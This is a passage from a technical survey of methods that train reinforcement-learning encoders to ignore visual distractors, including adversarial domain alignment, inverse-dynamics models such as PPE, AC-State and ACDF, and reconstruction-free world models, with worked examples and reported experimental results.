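where β is a weight and the reversal layer sits between the encoder and the classifier. Two gradients therefore reach the encoder: the critic's, and the reversed gradient of the classifier. The actor uses the encoder's output, but its loss does not update the encoder.

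So only the critic's loss keeps information about the task in the representation. If the encoder maps every observation to the same vector, no classifier can tell the backgrounds apart, so adversarial training does not prevent the collapse that can occur in DBC when rewards are rare.

An untrained classifier produces a gradient that is mostly noise, so Li and colleagues increase the reversal weight gradually. They use the same formula as Ganin and Lempitsky,

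λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first million environment steps. The weight is 0 at the start, 0.46 after 100,000 steps and 0.99 after 500,000.

The main experiment covered four DeepMind Control tasks with 3 random seeds. The agents trained with four still backgrounds and were tested with two others that had different colours and line shapes. DARL had higher test returns than RAD and DrQ on all four tasks, and a smaller gap between training and test returns. On some tasks its training returns were higher too. Training was only slightly slower with the classifier, at 23.4 seconds per episode compared with 20.4 for SAC.

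Li and colleagues also ran DBC with random cropping added, but could not get good results on some tasks. They gave every method a replay buffer of 100,000 transitions, a tenth of what DBC normally uses, so this comparison may understate DBC's performance.

They then tested the trained agents on six moving backgrounds, including bouncing coloured balls and a video of cars, without further training. For each agent, they measured how far the average representation moved from its position in training. On the cheetah task, SAC's return fell by 74.1% in the environment with the largest shift, while DARL's fell by 23.5%. The shift is measured in each agent's own representation, so the two figures may come from different backgrounds. DARL's returns also varied less across backgrounds. These results are encouraging for an agent trained on only four still pictures, but three seeds and two still test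 backgrounds are not much evidence.

### Using images from the target environment

Roy and Konidaris (2020), in *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion*, address an easier problem, in which the agent has images of the target environment where it will later work. Their method, WAPPO, trains the agent using rewards from one source environment and a buffer of images from the target. The target images have no rewards, are in no particular order, and aren't paired with source images of the same situation. This setup suits a robot that trains in simulation and will work in a room that someone has already photographed, but it doesn't test whether the agent copes with unseen distractors, because the target's appearance is part of the training data.

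WAPPO replaces the classifier with a network f that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations:

W ≈ E_source[f(z)] − E_target[f(z)]

The network f learns to maximize this difference, within a limit on how steeply f can change, and the encoder learns to minimize it. Roy and Konidaris chose the Wasserstein distance because adversarial training against an ordinary classifier is often unstable. Once a classifier separates two environments perfectly, a small change to the encoder barely affects the classifier's output, so the encoder gets almost no gradient. The Wasserstein distance still falls as the two sets of representations move closer together. The drawback is that f has to be accurate, so it takes five training steps for each step of the agent.

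WAPPO builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that learns from the current policy's experience. Roy and Konidaris modified the 16 ProcGen games so that the source and target differed only in appearance. WAPPO had the highest target returns in 14 of the easy versions (5 trials each) and 12 of the hard ones (3 trials each). It did worse than plain PPO in the hard version of a maze game. On a cartpole task with changing colours, WAPPO did much better than PPO, but using a separate network to redraw target images in the style of the source worked better still.

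### Training without environment labels

DARL needs a label for every training background. Lee, Ahn and Park (2022), in *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, remove this requirement by generating new appearances during training. Their method, SAR, builds on an idea from style transfer, the technique that redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. Inside the encoder, an image becomes a stack of grids called channels, each of which responds to some visual feature. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of a channel, taken over all positions, largely reflect colour and texture. A generator network replaces them with new values b and g:

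z_new = g (z − μ)/σ + b

Repainting the wall behind the two-place robot changes the average values of the channels that respond to colour. The formula simulates this change but keeps the pattern within each channel, which shows where the robot is.

The generator is the adversary and learns to choose the b and g that change the policy's actions the most, while the actor learns to choose the same actions for z and z_new. A further loss keeps the critic's two value estimates close. None of this requires environment labels. However, a person walking through the background changes the pattern within the channels, which the generator can't imitate by changing the channels' means and standard deviations.

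Lee and colleagues compared eight methods on eight ProcGen games, with 3 runs each. SAR had the best average rank, 2.9, followed by a data augmentation method with 3.1. DARL ranked 4.5, barely ahead of plain PPO with 4.9, and in the shooting game Starpilot it scored 22.0 against PPO's 30.4. Results varied a lot between runs, so the individual scores are uncertain, but DARL did not show the clear advantage it had on the DeepMind Control tasks. This may be because ProcGen levels normally differ in layout as well as appearance, so information that identifies a level may also matter to the task.

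SAR's scores on the Distracting Control Suite were less impressive than its ranks. This benchmark adds background videos, colour changes and camera movement to DeepMind Control tasks. On the walker task with moderate distractors, SAR scored 139 out of a possible 1,000 and DrQ scored 126. Without distractors, SAR scored only 325 and DrQ scored 930. On the reacher task without distractors, SAR scored 177 and the best method scored 960. Lee and colleagues suggest that the additional losses may hurt performance when the test images are clean, and that using too few training styles may have let the generator overpower the actor.

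### When the task itself reveals the environment

All methods that hide the environment from a classifier share a problem already noted for MISA, which is that the task state can itself reveal the environment. Suppose the two-place robot trains in a house with red walls and a house with blue walls, and collects equally many images in each. It is at R in 90% of the red images and 50% of the blue ones. An encoder that reports only the place is exactly what the agent needs, but a classifier can still use its output to identify the house:

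| Encoder's output | Share of all images, red house | Share of all images, blue house | Classifier's best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 45% | 25% | red |
| L | 5% | 25% | blue |

The classifier is right in 45% + 25% = 70% of cases, although the encoder has discarded the colour completely. In general, if the robot is at R with frequency p in one house and q in the other, the best accuracy is

½ + |p − q|/2

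The classifier's accuracy falls to 50% only if the encoder's output has the same distribution in both houses. An encoder that ignores colour can only achieve this by ignoring the place as well. If it produces some output with probability u at R and v at L, that output has frequency 0.9u + 0.1v in the red house and 0.5u + 0.5v in the blue one. These frequencies are equal only if u = v, in which case the output carries no information about the place.

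An encoder that responds to colour can keep more information. It could report the place correctly in the red house, and in the blue house report R for every image at R and for 80% of the images at L. Both houses would then produce R in 90% of cases, and the classifier would be right only half the time. But this encoder must use the wall colour to determine when to misreport the place, so the adversarial loss would favour an encoder that reacts to the distractor over one that ignores it. During training the critic's loss penalises such errors, so the outcome depends on the weights of the two losses.

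### A lower bound on the errors

The example also shows how many errors perfect alignment must cause. The best action is "stay" at R and "switch" at L, so "stay" is correct for 90% of red images and 50% of blue ones. Any policy that uses a perfectly aligned representation chooses "stay" equally often for both colors, so its error rates on red and blue images must add up to at least 40%.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general bound for tasks with two possible answers. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the error rates in two environments, Y₁ and Y₂ the distributions of the correct answers, and Z₁ and Z₂ the distributions of the representations. If d(Y₁,Y₂) is at least d(Z₁,Z₂), then

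ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½ (d(Y₁,Y₂) − d(Z₁,Z₂))²

Here d is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The proof rests on two facts. A predictor cannot make its answers differ more between environments than the representations do, and within each environment, the distance between its answers and the correct ones is at most the square root of its error rate. The triangle inequality then gives

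d(Y₁,Y₂) ≤ d(Z₁,Z₂) + √ε₁ + √ε₂

from which the bound follows.

For the two houses, d(Y₁,Y₂)² is about 0.147, so with perfect alignment the two error rates must sum to at least 7.3%. The true minimum is 40%, so the bound is loose here, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always tight. An encoder that encodes only the place makes the two distances equal. The bound is then zero, correctly, because a policy using this encoder can avoid all errors.

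Equal proportions are necessary for perfect alignment without errors, but they are not sufficient. Suppose the robot is at R half the time in both houses, and the encoder outputs the true place in the red house and the opposite place in the blue one. The classifier can do no better than chance, yet any policy that is right in one house is wrong in the other. In a similar numerical example by Zhao and colleagues, one rule classifies both environments without error before encoding. After encoding, the representations are perfectly aligned, but every rule's error rates in the two environments add up to 1.

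This case is a bigger problem for WAPPO than for DARL. DARL collects rewards in every training environment, so the swap would increase its critic's error. WAPPO has no rewards from the target, and swapping the places doesn't increase its loss. Roy and Konidaris criticise an earlier method for matching images that show different hidden states, but matching two whole distributions doesn't guarantee the right pairs either.

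Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of too much alignment. They trained a digit classifier with gradient reversal on four pairs of datasets with differing proportions of digits. Accuracy on the target dataset rose quickly during the first 10 iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source dataset kept rising. This fits the theory, although other overtraining could produce a similar decline.

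### Why changing policies make the problem recur

In supervised learning, a researcher who knows the proportions can correct them once, for example by selecting equal numbers of each digit, but in reinforcement learning the proportions depend on the policy, which changes throughout training.

Suppose the robot is initially at R half the time in both houses, but happens to find the reward in the red house first. The policy learns to go to R when the wall is red, while the robot still wanders at random when it is blue. The robot might soon be at R in 90% of the red images and 50% of the blue ones, and the classifier then penalises the encoder for representing the robot's location. The replay buffer prolongs the problem because it keeps these images after the policy has improved.

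An encoder that ignored colour would end the conflict. The policy would be noise-free, and with the same starting distribution in both houses, the robot would visit each place equally often in both. But as with the policy-dependent metric, training is not guaranteed to reach such an encoder. DARL's schedule may make this harder, because the reversal weight is close to zero at the start, when the policy can come to depend on the background.

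The problem is worse when the agent behaves more differently across environments. In Li and colleagues' experiments, one policy controlled the same robot with the same dynamics in front of four backgrounds. If the robot's poses were similar in all four, information about the robot would have done little to help the classifier identify the background, so training would have put little pressure on the encoder to discard it. This may help to explain DARL's good results there.

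### Matching images that show the same state

One response is to collect images whose hidden states match. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) does this for robots that receive an image of a goal and must achieve it. The environments share their hidden states and dynamics but differ in background and other visual details. Han and colleagues call an encoder perfectly aligned if it gives two images from any of the environments the same representation if and only if they show the same hidden state. The "only if" condition rules out an encoder that gives every image the same representation.

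Their method records a sequence of actions in one environment and replays it in the others, regardless of what the agent sees there. If the two-place robot starts at L in both the red-walled and the blue-walled house and performs "switch, stay, stay", it will be at R in all the images that follow, so its place can't be used to identify the house. Such images make up only 15% of the data, because replaying old actions is a poor way to explore.

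Instead of a classifier, Han and colleagues use one loss that reduces the difference between the average features of matched images in different environments, and another that pushes apart randomly chosen images from the same environment. The decoder must also be able to reconstruct the image from the encoder's features, but it receives the environment's label, so it can supply the background itself.

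The experiments used a simulated robot arm, with three training environments, unseen test environments and 7 seeds. The table gives the remaining error for each task, so lower is better. Skew-Fit is the underlying algorithm, and the last column gives its error when trained in a single environment, as a reference for good performance.

| Task and measure | Skew-Fit, unseen environments | With matched images, unseen environments | Skew-Fit, one training environment |
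|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, distance of the hand | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Open a door, difference in angle | 0.194 | 0.106 | 0.057 |
| Push a puck, distance of the puck | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
| Pick up an object, distance of the object | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.020 |

The method closed between half and two thirds of the gap on each of the four tasks. MISA and DBC did worse than plain Skew-Fit on all four, even though they received the exact distance to the goal as their reward. Han and colleagues suspect that these methods would need a separate encoder for every goal.

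In another test on the door task, Han and colleagues kept the alignment loss but applied it to ordinary, unmatched images. The encoder mixed up different states, so the agent failed to learn the task well even in its training environments. This loss compares averages instead of using a classifier, but the problem has the same cause as in the 70% example, which is that the agent visits different states in different environments.

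Replaying actions works only if the starting states and transitions are nearly deterministic. If "switch" sometimes fails, the two robots can end up in different places after a few steps. The experimenter must also be able to run the same actions in every environment. The method of Han and colleagues also requires static backgrounds during training.

Another reply is to align representations separately for each correct answer. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls ordinary alignment "fundamentally flawed" when the proportions of answers differ, and develops this conditional form. For the robot, the classifier would compare red-R images only with blue-R images, and red-L images only with blue-L images. If every comparison uses equal numbers of images from each house, an encoder that reports only the place keeps the classifier's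 accuracy at 50%, so the encoder is not penalized for keeping the place.

However, the agent does not know the place in advance, because the encoder must learn to identify it. A supervised learner can group its source images by label, but a reinforcement learner needs a substitute for labels. Rewards would work for the two-place robot, which receives 1 at R and 0 at L. But if rewards were rare, nearly all images would fall into the same group, and conditional alignment would become ordinary alignment.

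### What the classifier cannot detect

Even with matched states, an encoder can retain some distractors, because the classifier only penalises information that distinguishes the labelled environments. If each house has a lamp that is on in half of the episodes, the lamp's state doesn't help identify the house, so the encoder may continue to represent it. The same is true of movement that looks alike in all the background videos. Removing such distractors would require more detailed labels, such as whether the lamp is on or off, and whoever chose the labels would need to know beforehand what the distractors were.

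A classifier can also fail because it is too weak. DARL's has one hidden layer of 100 units, whereas WAPPO's network f has eight layers of 512. If a small classifier performs at chance level, the encoder may have removed the background or stored it in a form the classifier cannot detect. Li and colleagues support their claim of removal with two-dimensional plots in which DARL's representations of different backgrounds overlap, but this is weak evidence. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) found that representations from two environments aligned in a low-dimensional space, yet a newly trained two-layer network could easily tell them apart. Training a new, larger classifier on the finished encoder would be a better check.

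The gradient from a strong classifier can vanish once the classifier separates the environments perfectly. Li and colleagues tried a common remedy, which trains the encoder to make the classifier give every background the same probability. This variant had slightly lower test returns than gradient reversal, varied more between runs and took 30.3 seconds per episode instead of 23.4.

Finally, a classifier trained on red and blue walls does not constrain what the encoder outputs for a green one. Han and colleagues derive a bound on the loss of performance in a new environment, but it includes the distance between the training and test environments, which they find hard to quantify in general. In their experiments, however, aligning the training environments also made the representations of unseen ones more consistent. This result supports training on varied backgrounds, but it does not guarantee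 that the encoder will ignore any particular new one.

### Recent uses in robot learning

Robot researchers still use gradient reversal, mostly when they have data from the place where the robot will work. *Attribute-Based Robotic Grasping with Data-Efficient Adaptation* (2025) uses it to adapt a grasping system to new objects, lighting and scenes. The method needs a dataset from the new environment, which it builds by cutting objects out of photographs, shifting and rotating them, and pasting them onto a background.

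*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) applies it to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These models learn from demonstrations, and if the demonstrations of each task come from a different camera position, a model can learn to recognise the task by the viewpoint and ignore the instruction. The paper tests for this by combining the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of another. Some models then perform the task that matches the viewpoint, but others trained on the same data do not, so architecture matters too.

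Task scrubbing, proposed by Gerigk and colleagues, attaches a classifier to the visual features and reverses its gradient. The classifier predicts the task, which the instruction already specifies, so the model doesn't need to get this information from the images. In simulation and on real robots, task scrubbing made models more reliable with unfamiliar combinations and often eliminated their dependence on the viewpoint. The adversarial loss keeps changing the visual features during training, which makes the instruction the more dependable signal. It is not meant to remove all information about the task from the features, which Gerigk and colleagues consider infeasible when the viewpoints differ strongly. The weight of this loss needs tuning for each model and setting.

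A related problem is co-training, in which one policy learns from many simulated demonstrations and a few real ones. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) aligns the two kinds of images with unbalanced optimal transport, which, unlike the transport problem behind the Wasserstein distance, can leave some of the probability unmatched. This suits data in which some situations are common in simulation but rare or absent in the real demonstrations. In the two-house example, such a method could leave the surplus red-R images unmatched instead of pairing them with blue-L images.

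Alignment can also hurt performance when the environments differ in more than appearance. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* reports that performance fell after adding a penalty for unaligned representations. On one task, policies did worse when two simulators differed only in physics than when they also differed in appearance. A visible difference lets the policy recognise which physics applies and adjust its actions. An encoder that hides this difference from a classifier also removes it from the policy's input.

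## Keeping only what the agent's actions can change

The methods in this section train an encoder to keep what the agent's actions influence and discard the rest. Adversarial training needs a label for every environment and bisimulation distances need rewards, but these methods need neither because they learn from the agent's own actions, which are always available. Their criterion is causal, like the variable selection of Zhang and colleagues, but it concerns the effects of the action instead of the causes of the reward.

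### Predicting the action from two images

An inverse model takes the representations of two images and predicts the action that the agent took between them. Training it together with the encoder rewards the encoder for keeping whatever helps identify the action. For the two-place robot, a change of place means "switch" and no change means "stay". The wall's colour is the same in both images, so it does not help identify the action.

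In an exogenous block MDP, this holds for any distractor. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action a, given image x before it and x' after it, is proportional to

π(a|x) p(s'|s,a) p(n'|n) q(x'|s',n')

The last two factors are the same for every action, so they cancel when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. If the policy is noise-free, π(a|x) equals π(a|s), and what remains is

P(a|x,x') = π(a|s) p(s'|s,a) / Σ_b π(b|s) p(s'|s,b)

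The best possible prediction therefore depends only on the task states, however the distractors move. The same argument works for images several steps apart.

Distractors can help predict the action if the policy reacts to them. Suppose the robot is at L in two images taken two steps apart, so it either stayed twice or switched twice. If it chooses between staying and switching with equal probability at every step, the colour of the wall doesn't help predict the first action. But if it stays in front of red walls and switches in front of blue ones, the colour reveals the first action, and training will favour an encoder that keeps the colour.

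### Why one step is not enough

A one-step inverse model can make perfect predictions even when its encoder gives different states the same output. For example, a robot is in a corridor with five places, numbered 1 to 5. It can move left or right, and moving into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. The encoder outputs A at places 1 and 4, B at places 2 and 5, and C at place 3.

| Output before | Output after | Possible moves | Action |
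|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 to 1 | left |
| A | B | 1 to 2, 4 to 5 | right |
| A | C | 4 to 3 | left |
| B | A | 2 to 1, 5 to 4 | left |
| B | B | 5 to 5 | right |
| B | C | 2 to 3 | right |
| C | A | 3 to 4 | right |
| C | B | 3 to 2 | left |

Each pair of outputs is compatible with only one action, so the inverse model never makes a mistake. But an agent using this encoder could not tell place 1 from place 4, which would matter if only one of them had a reward.

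The problem shows up when the model has to predict the first of two actions. From place 2, two moves to the left lead to place 1 and two moves to the right lead to place 4, so the model has to distinguish 1 from 4 to predict which way the robot moved first. From place 4, two moves to the left lead to place 2 and two to the right lead to place 5, so it also has to distinguish 2 from 5.

### Earlier methods and persistent noise

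Efroni and colleagues prove that one-step inverse models can fail even if every episode starts in the same state and nothing is random. Their example contains two states that cannot be reached in one step from any common state, so a one-step model can give both the same representation. Merging them also hampers exploration, because an agent that plans a fixed route to the merged pair will reach one of the two states and may never visit the other.

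Other approaches instead keep too much information. HOMER, a contrastive method with guarantees for ordinary block MDPs, learns to distinguish real transitions from fake ones that combine unrelated images. If the wall keeps its colour during an episode, a transition from a red wall to a blue one must be fake, so representing colour helps the encoder spot fakes. HOMER then needs a separate abstract state for every combination of task state and noise. Efroni and colleagues find a similar dependence on the noise in FLAMBE, which models transitions between observations. Autoencoders, which learn by reconstruction, may even encode noise rather than the task state when the noise varies more.

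They also examine the Bellman rank, a general measure of how difficult a reinforcement-learning problem is. They construct a problem with only two task states in which this rank grows in proportion to the number of values the noise can take. General-purpose algorithms whose guarantees depend on the Bellman rank could therefore need enormous amounts of data for a simple task with a complicated background.

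### Predicting the whole path

Their own algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), predicts the entire sequence of actions that led to an image. It calls such a sequence a path, and the agent follows each path without looking at the images. For each time step, PPE does the following:

1. Extend every path kept from the previous step by every possible action.
2. Repeatedly pick one of the extended paths at random, follow it from the start and record the final image.
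3. Train a classifier to predict from this image which path the agent followed.
4. Compare the classifier's probabilities for each pair of paths. If they are nearly the same on all images, the paths lead to the same task state, so delete one of them.

Suppose the robot always starts at place 3 of the corridor. It can take four two-step paths. Left-left ends at place 1, right-right ends at place 5, and both left-right and right-left return to place 3. Given an image of place 3, a perfect classifier assigns left-right and right-left a probability of ½ each, whatever the background shows, so PPE deletes one of them. Left-left has a probability of 1 at place 1 and 0 elsewhere, and right-right has a probability of 1 at place 5 and 0 elsewhere, so PPE keeps both.

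Fixed paths are noise-free by construction, which the proof requires. With S task states, A actions and episodes of H steps, PPE needs a number of episodes proportional to

S²A²H ln(|F|SAH/δ)

where |F| is the number of classifiers it can choose from and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The number of noise values does not appear. The price is a strict limit on randomness in the task itself, because the transition probabilities may differ from those of a deterministic model by at most 1/(4SH) in total. With 100 task states and 20 steps, this is 1/8,000. The starting task state must also be almost the same in every episode.

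Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a "combination lock", in which one wrong action among ten makes the main reward unreachable for the rest of the episode. The observations were vectors containing random bits that changed slowly over time. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO with an exploration bonus solved only the two shortest, and plain PPO, HOMER, a one-step inverse method and DBC solved none within 500,000 episodes. They also tested PPE on images of a 7 by 7 grid world with five ellipses drifting in front of the scene. After 200,000 episodes per time step, which is a lot of data for such a small grid, PPE made no wrong merges, and an agent planning with its model earned the optimal return.

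### AC-State

Returning to a fixed starting state is often impractical for a robot. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, remove this requirement with AC-State, which can learn from one long, uninterrupted run. It takes two images that are k steps apart and predicts only the first action between them. The loss is

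−log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k)

where f is the encoder and k is drawn at random between 1 and a maximum K. Among all encoders with the lowest possible loss, AC-State seeks the one with the fewest distinct outputs. The second condition is essential, because an encoder that simply copied the image would predict actions just as well. In practice, a bottleneck replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes.

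Lamb and colleagues argue that this encoder recovers exactly the task state, given unlimited data and the following assumptions:

- The number of task states is finite.
- Actions have deterministic effects on the task state, although the noise may be random.
- The agent can get from any task state to any other within D steps. D is called the diameter.
- The policy that collects the data is noise-free and tries every action in every task state.

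The finiteness assumption rules out continuous control and makes problems with many objects infeasible. The bounded-diameter assumption excludes irreversible events, such as a robot breaking.

The main test of AC-State used a real robot arm that moved between nine positions. The arm took random actions for six hours while a television, flashing lights, moving toy birds and passing people served as distractors. The arm's true position could be read from AC-State's output with 99.83% accuracy, compared with 86.75% for a one-step inverse model and at most about 33% for an autoencoder, a contrastive method and a model that predicted future images. The one-step model merged three positions in the middle row, the same kind of error as in the corridor.

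In another test, the agent moved through a maze while eight other agents wandered through mazes of their own in the same image. A third of all actions sent it back to the start, so random movement explored poorly. AC-State planned routes to rarely visited states and reached all 68 states within 25,000 steps, while the three alternatives reached between 20 and 25. However, AC-State needed a long enough list of codes, and with 50 codes instead of 80 it explored only 81% of the maze.

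### When more steps do not help

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found an error in the argument for AC-State: it assumed that looking D steps ahead is always enough. Their counterexample has four places. From a junction a, "left" leads through b and c back to a, while "right" leads through d back to a. At b, c and d both actions have the same effect, so only the choice at a matters. Getting from one place to another requires at most three steps, for example from b to d, so D is 3.

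| Steps after leaving a | Possible places if the first action was left | Possible places if it was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d |
| 2 | c | a |
| 3 | a | b or d |
| 4 | b or d | a or c |

The model is given the number of steps, so it has to distinguish two places only if they occur in the same row. For c and d, this first happens after four steps, so with K = 3, AC-State can give them the same output without losing accuracy. Levine and colleagues prove that K = 2D² + D is enough if any value of K is. That is 21 in this example, far more than necessary, but they also construct environments in which K must be at least about D²/2.

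In some environments no K is large enough. Suppose the right-hand route also has two places, d and e, before it returns to a. Both loops then take three steps, and the robot can never reach b and c from the same place in the same number of steps. AC-State merges b with c and d with e. The merged states behave inconsistently, since a step from b leads to c and so stays in their merged state, while a step from c leads to a.

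The corrected method, ACDF, penalises this inconsistency by adding a forward model that predicts the encoder's next output from its current output and the action. If K is large enough to cover the pairs of states that inverse prediction can separate, any encoder that minimises the combined loss is correct. On AC-State's own maze, both methods succeeded in 20 out of 20 runs. In a version with periodic movement, AC-State succeeded in 1 run out of 20 and ACDF in 19. Levine and colleagues call the failures edge cases, because K = D is sufficient if the agent can stay put in even one state. Many real systems have such a state, but a moving vehicle, for example, may not be able to stop at once.

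The forward model also clarifies an example that Lamb and colleagues use against one-step models. Six states form a ring, the agent moves one place in either direction at every step, and the encoder merges opposite places. Predicting further ahead does not separate the merged states, and they also pass the forward test, because a ring of six is equivalent to a ring of three plus a clock that alternates between odd and even regardless of the action. The clock meets the definition of noise, so merging opposite places is correct by this criterion. Merging two opposite places would still be a mistake if only one of them held a reward.

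### Action-bisimulation

Long prediction horizons have a practical drawback when the data come from random actions. After many random steps, the final image contains little information about the first action. A one-step model avoids this, but it is short-sighted and may represent a wall only when the agent is right next to it. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, start with a one-step encoder ψ and extend it with the recursion of a bisimulation metric:

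d(s,t) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖₁ + c E_a[W(d)(P(·|s,a), P(·|t,a))]

In the distance d, the difference between one-step representations replaces the difference in rewards, and the average over random actions replaces the maximum. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A second encoder then learns representations whose distances match d, much as in DBC.

Two situations that differ only in a distant wall have the same one-step representation, but some sequences of actions bring the agent to the wall, where the representations differ. The recursion carries this difference back to the earlier situations, multiplying it by c at every step. It also fixes the corridor example. Places 1 and 4 share the output A, but "left" leads from place 1 to another A and from place 4 to a C, so the distance between them is positive.

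Rudolph and colleagues tested action-bisimulation on a maze in which a small agent had to move between obstacles to reach a goal, with video clips as the background. They trained the encoder on random actions without rewards, then fine-tuned it with PPO on the task. Over 5 seeds, the videos changed action-bisimulation's performance only marginally, while all the other methods, including one-step and multi-step inverse models, did much worse than on plain backgrounds.

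The multi-step model's encoder grouped images with similar backgrounds, which is surprising because random actions do not depend on the background, so it should be useless for predicting them. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that the cause is the correlation between successive video frames. The theory allows this result, because it covers only the smallest encoder that predicts perfectly with unlimited data. A network with spare capacity can keep the background without predicting any worse, or use it to memorise which actions followed which frames. Action-bisimulation also has a weakness, because its one-step encoder may miss some of what the agent controls.

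### Data from a policy that reacts to noise

A policy trained on images may already depend on the background, so its data can violate the central assumption of inverse models. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) measured the effect on AC-State. The agent moved through a two-dimensional maze and observed its position and one noise variable. Each action combined a movement towards a fixed goal with a movement that depended on the noise. When the policy was 95% independent of the noise, AC-State's encoder largely ignored it. At 60% and then 20% independence, the encoder represented the noise increasingly strongly. These observations were short lists of numbers, but the derivation above predicts the same for images.

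Bastankhah and colleagues propose learning the policy and the representation together by maximising empowerment, the amount of information that the agent's choice of behaviour provides about the states it will reach. Reacting to irrelevant noise cannot increase empowerment. They prove that at least one optimal set of behaviours ignores the noise, but others may not, so the guarantee also requires assuming that the agent prefers the simplest optimal policy. In three simulated environments, including a kitchen task with images, the learned representations varied roughly a thousand times or more as strongly with the relevant variables as with added random noise. To guarantee that the representation is also complete, they further require deterministic transitions and a state from which the agent can reach both members of any pair of states in the same fixed number of steps.

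### Continuous states and actions inferred from video

Inverse prediction is also useful outside the finite setting of these proofs. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, combine a one-step inverse model h with a forward model g for continuous states and actions. With z and z' for the representations before and after action a, the loss is

‖g(z,a) − z'‖² + λ ‖h(z,z') − a‖²

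The forward term alone would allow the encoder to collapse to a constant, and the inverse term prevents this. In a simple test, the agent controlled one dot while another moved at random. The representation varied along two main directions, which matched the two coordinates of the controlled dot, and ignored the other dot.

The random dot is easy for this loss to exclude because its movement is unpredictable, so encoding it would increase the forward error. A wall that keeps its colour, or a looping video, is predictable and would add no such error, so neither term pushes the encoder to discard it. Ivashkov and colleagues also warn that a biased policy can create distractors that correlate with the actions. In planning tests without added distractors, their model reached the goal in 84% of attempts on a cube-moving task, compared with 59% for LeWM's method of preventing collapse. The two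 performed about equally on three simpler tasks.

All these methods need a record of the actions, which most videos lack. Latent-action models try to infer the actions by computing a short code from two successive frames, trained so that the first frame and the code together predict the second. This objective doesn't require the code to describe the agent's action. If a television behind the two-place robot changes more pixels than the robot does, a code with limited capacity predicts the next frame better by describing the television. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* studies this problem in exogenous block MDPs. The cancellation that protects an ordinary inverse model depends on training it to predict the true action, whereas a latent-action model is trained to predict the next frame.

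### Goals that the agent cannot move

The main drawback of keeping only what actions can change is that the reward may depend on something else. Bastankhah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of things the agent cannot influence. Some, such as a wall in the robot's path, affect what its actions do, so a complete representation of control includes them. Others, such as the target in the reacher task, have no effect on how the arm moves. The target therefore doesn't help an inverse model predict actions, and the smallest encoder that predicts them will discard it, leaving the agent unable to tell where to reach. A bisimulation metric would keep the target because its position affects the reward.

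A representation may lose information even about objects that the agent can move, if the agent moves them only indirectly. In one task tested by Ivashkov and colleagues, the agent pushes a block into position. A linear predictor explained 66% of the variation in the block's orientation from their representation, compared with 93% from LeWM's. The agent's own position was slightly easier to predict from their representation than from LeWM's. These results are consistent with a loss based only on identifying the agent's action, since the block is often irrelevant to that.

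The experiments mostly avoid the problem of fixed goals. Ivashkov and colleagues specify each goal with an image of the state to reach and pass it through the same encoder, so the goal consists of things the agent controls. Rudolph and colleagues let rewards adjust the encoder afterwards, which can bring back a target it had dropped. When rewards depend on the noise, Efroni and colleagues suggest that the agent can still use PPE's paths to explore every task state, but then learn its policy from the full images instead of the encoder's output.

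## World models trained without pixel reconstruction

A world model is a learned simulator. Given the current representation and an action, it predicts the next representation and the reward, so the agent can practise on imagined sequences. An encoder trained to predict rewards as well as movement can keep a fixed target that inverse models discard. The best-known world models for control belong to the Dreamer family, and most of them learn by reconstructing pixels.

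### Why rebuilding the image stores distractors

Dreamer has four parts, which *Contrastive World Models* sets out. The encoder q computes the representation z_t, or latent state, from the previous latent state, the last action and the new image x_t. The transition model predicts z_t without seeing the image. A reward model and a decoder then predict the reward and the image from z_t. Training maximises

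Σ_t [ ln p(x_t|z_t) + ln p(r_t|z_t) − KL(q(z_t|z_{t−1},a_{t−1},x_t) ‖ p(z_t|z_{t−1},a_{t−1})) ]

KL measures how far the encoder's output departs from the transition model's prediction, and it is zero when the two agree.

The first term covers every pixel, which in a 64 by 64 colour image means 12,288 numbers, while the reward term covers one. Suppose the two-place robot fills 100 of the 4,096 pixels. Drawing it in the wrong place makes about 200 pixels wrong, while drawing the wall in the wrong colour makes nearly 4,000 wrong. A latent state that could store only the robot's place or the wall's colour would therefore achieve a lower loss by storing the colour, unless the reward term had a very large weight. Like the forward loss of Ivashkov and colleagues, the KL term discourages the encoder from storing unpredictable distractors such as camera grain, but not a constant colour or a looping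 video.

Freed and colleagues identify another cause, Dreamer's assumption that the latent state contains everything from the past that helps predict the current image. If the camera turns away from a painting and later turns back, the latent state has to retain information about the painting while it is out of view.

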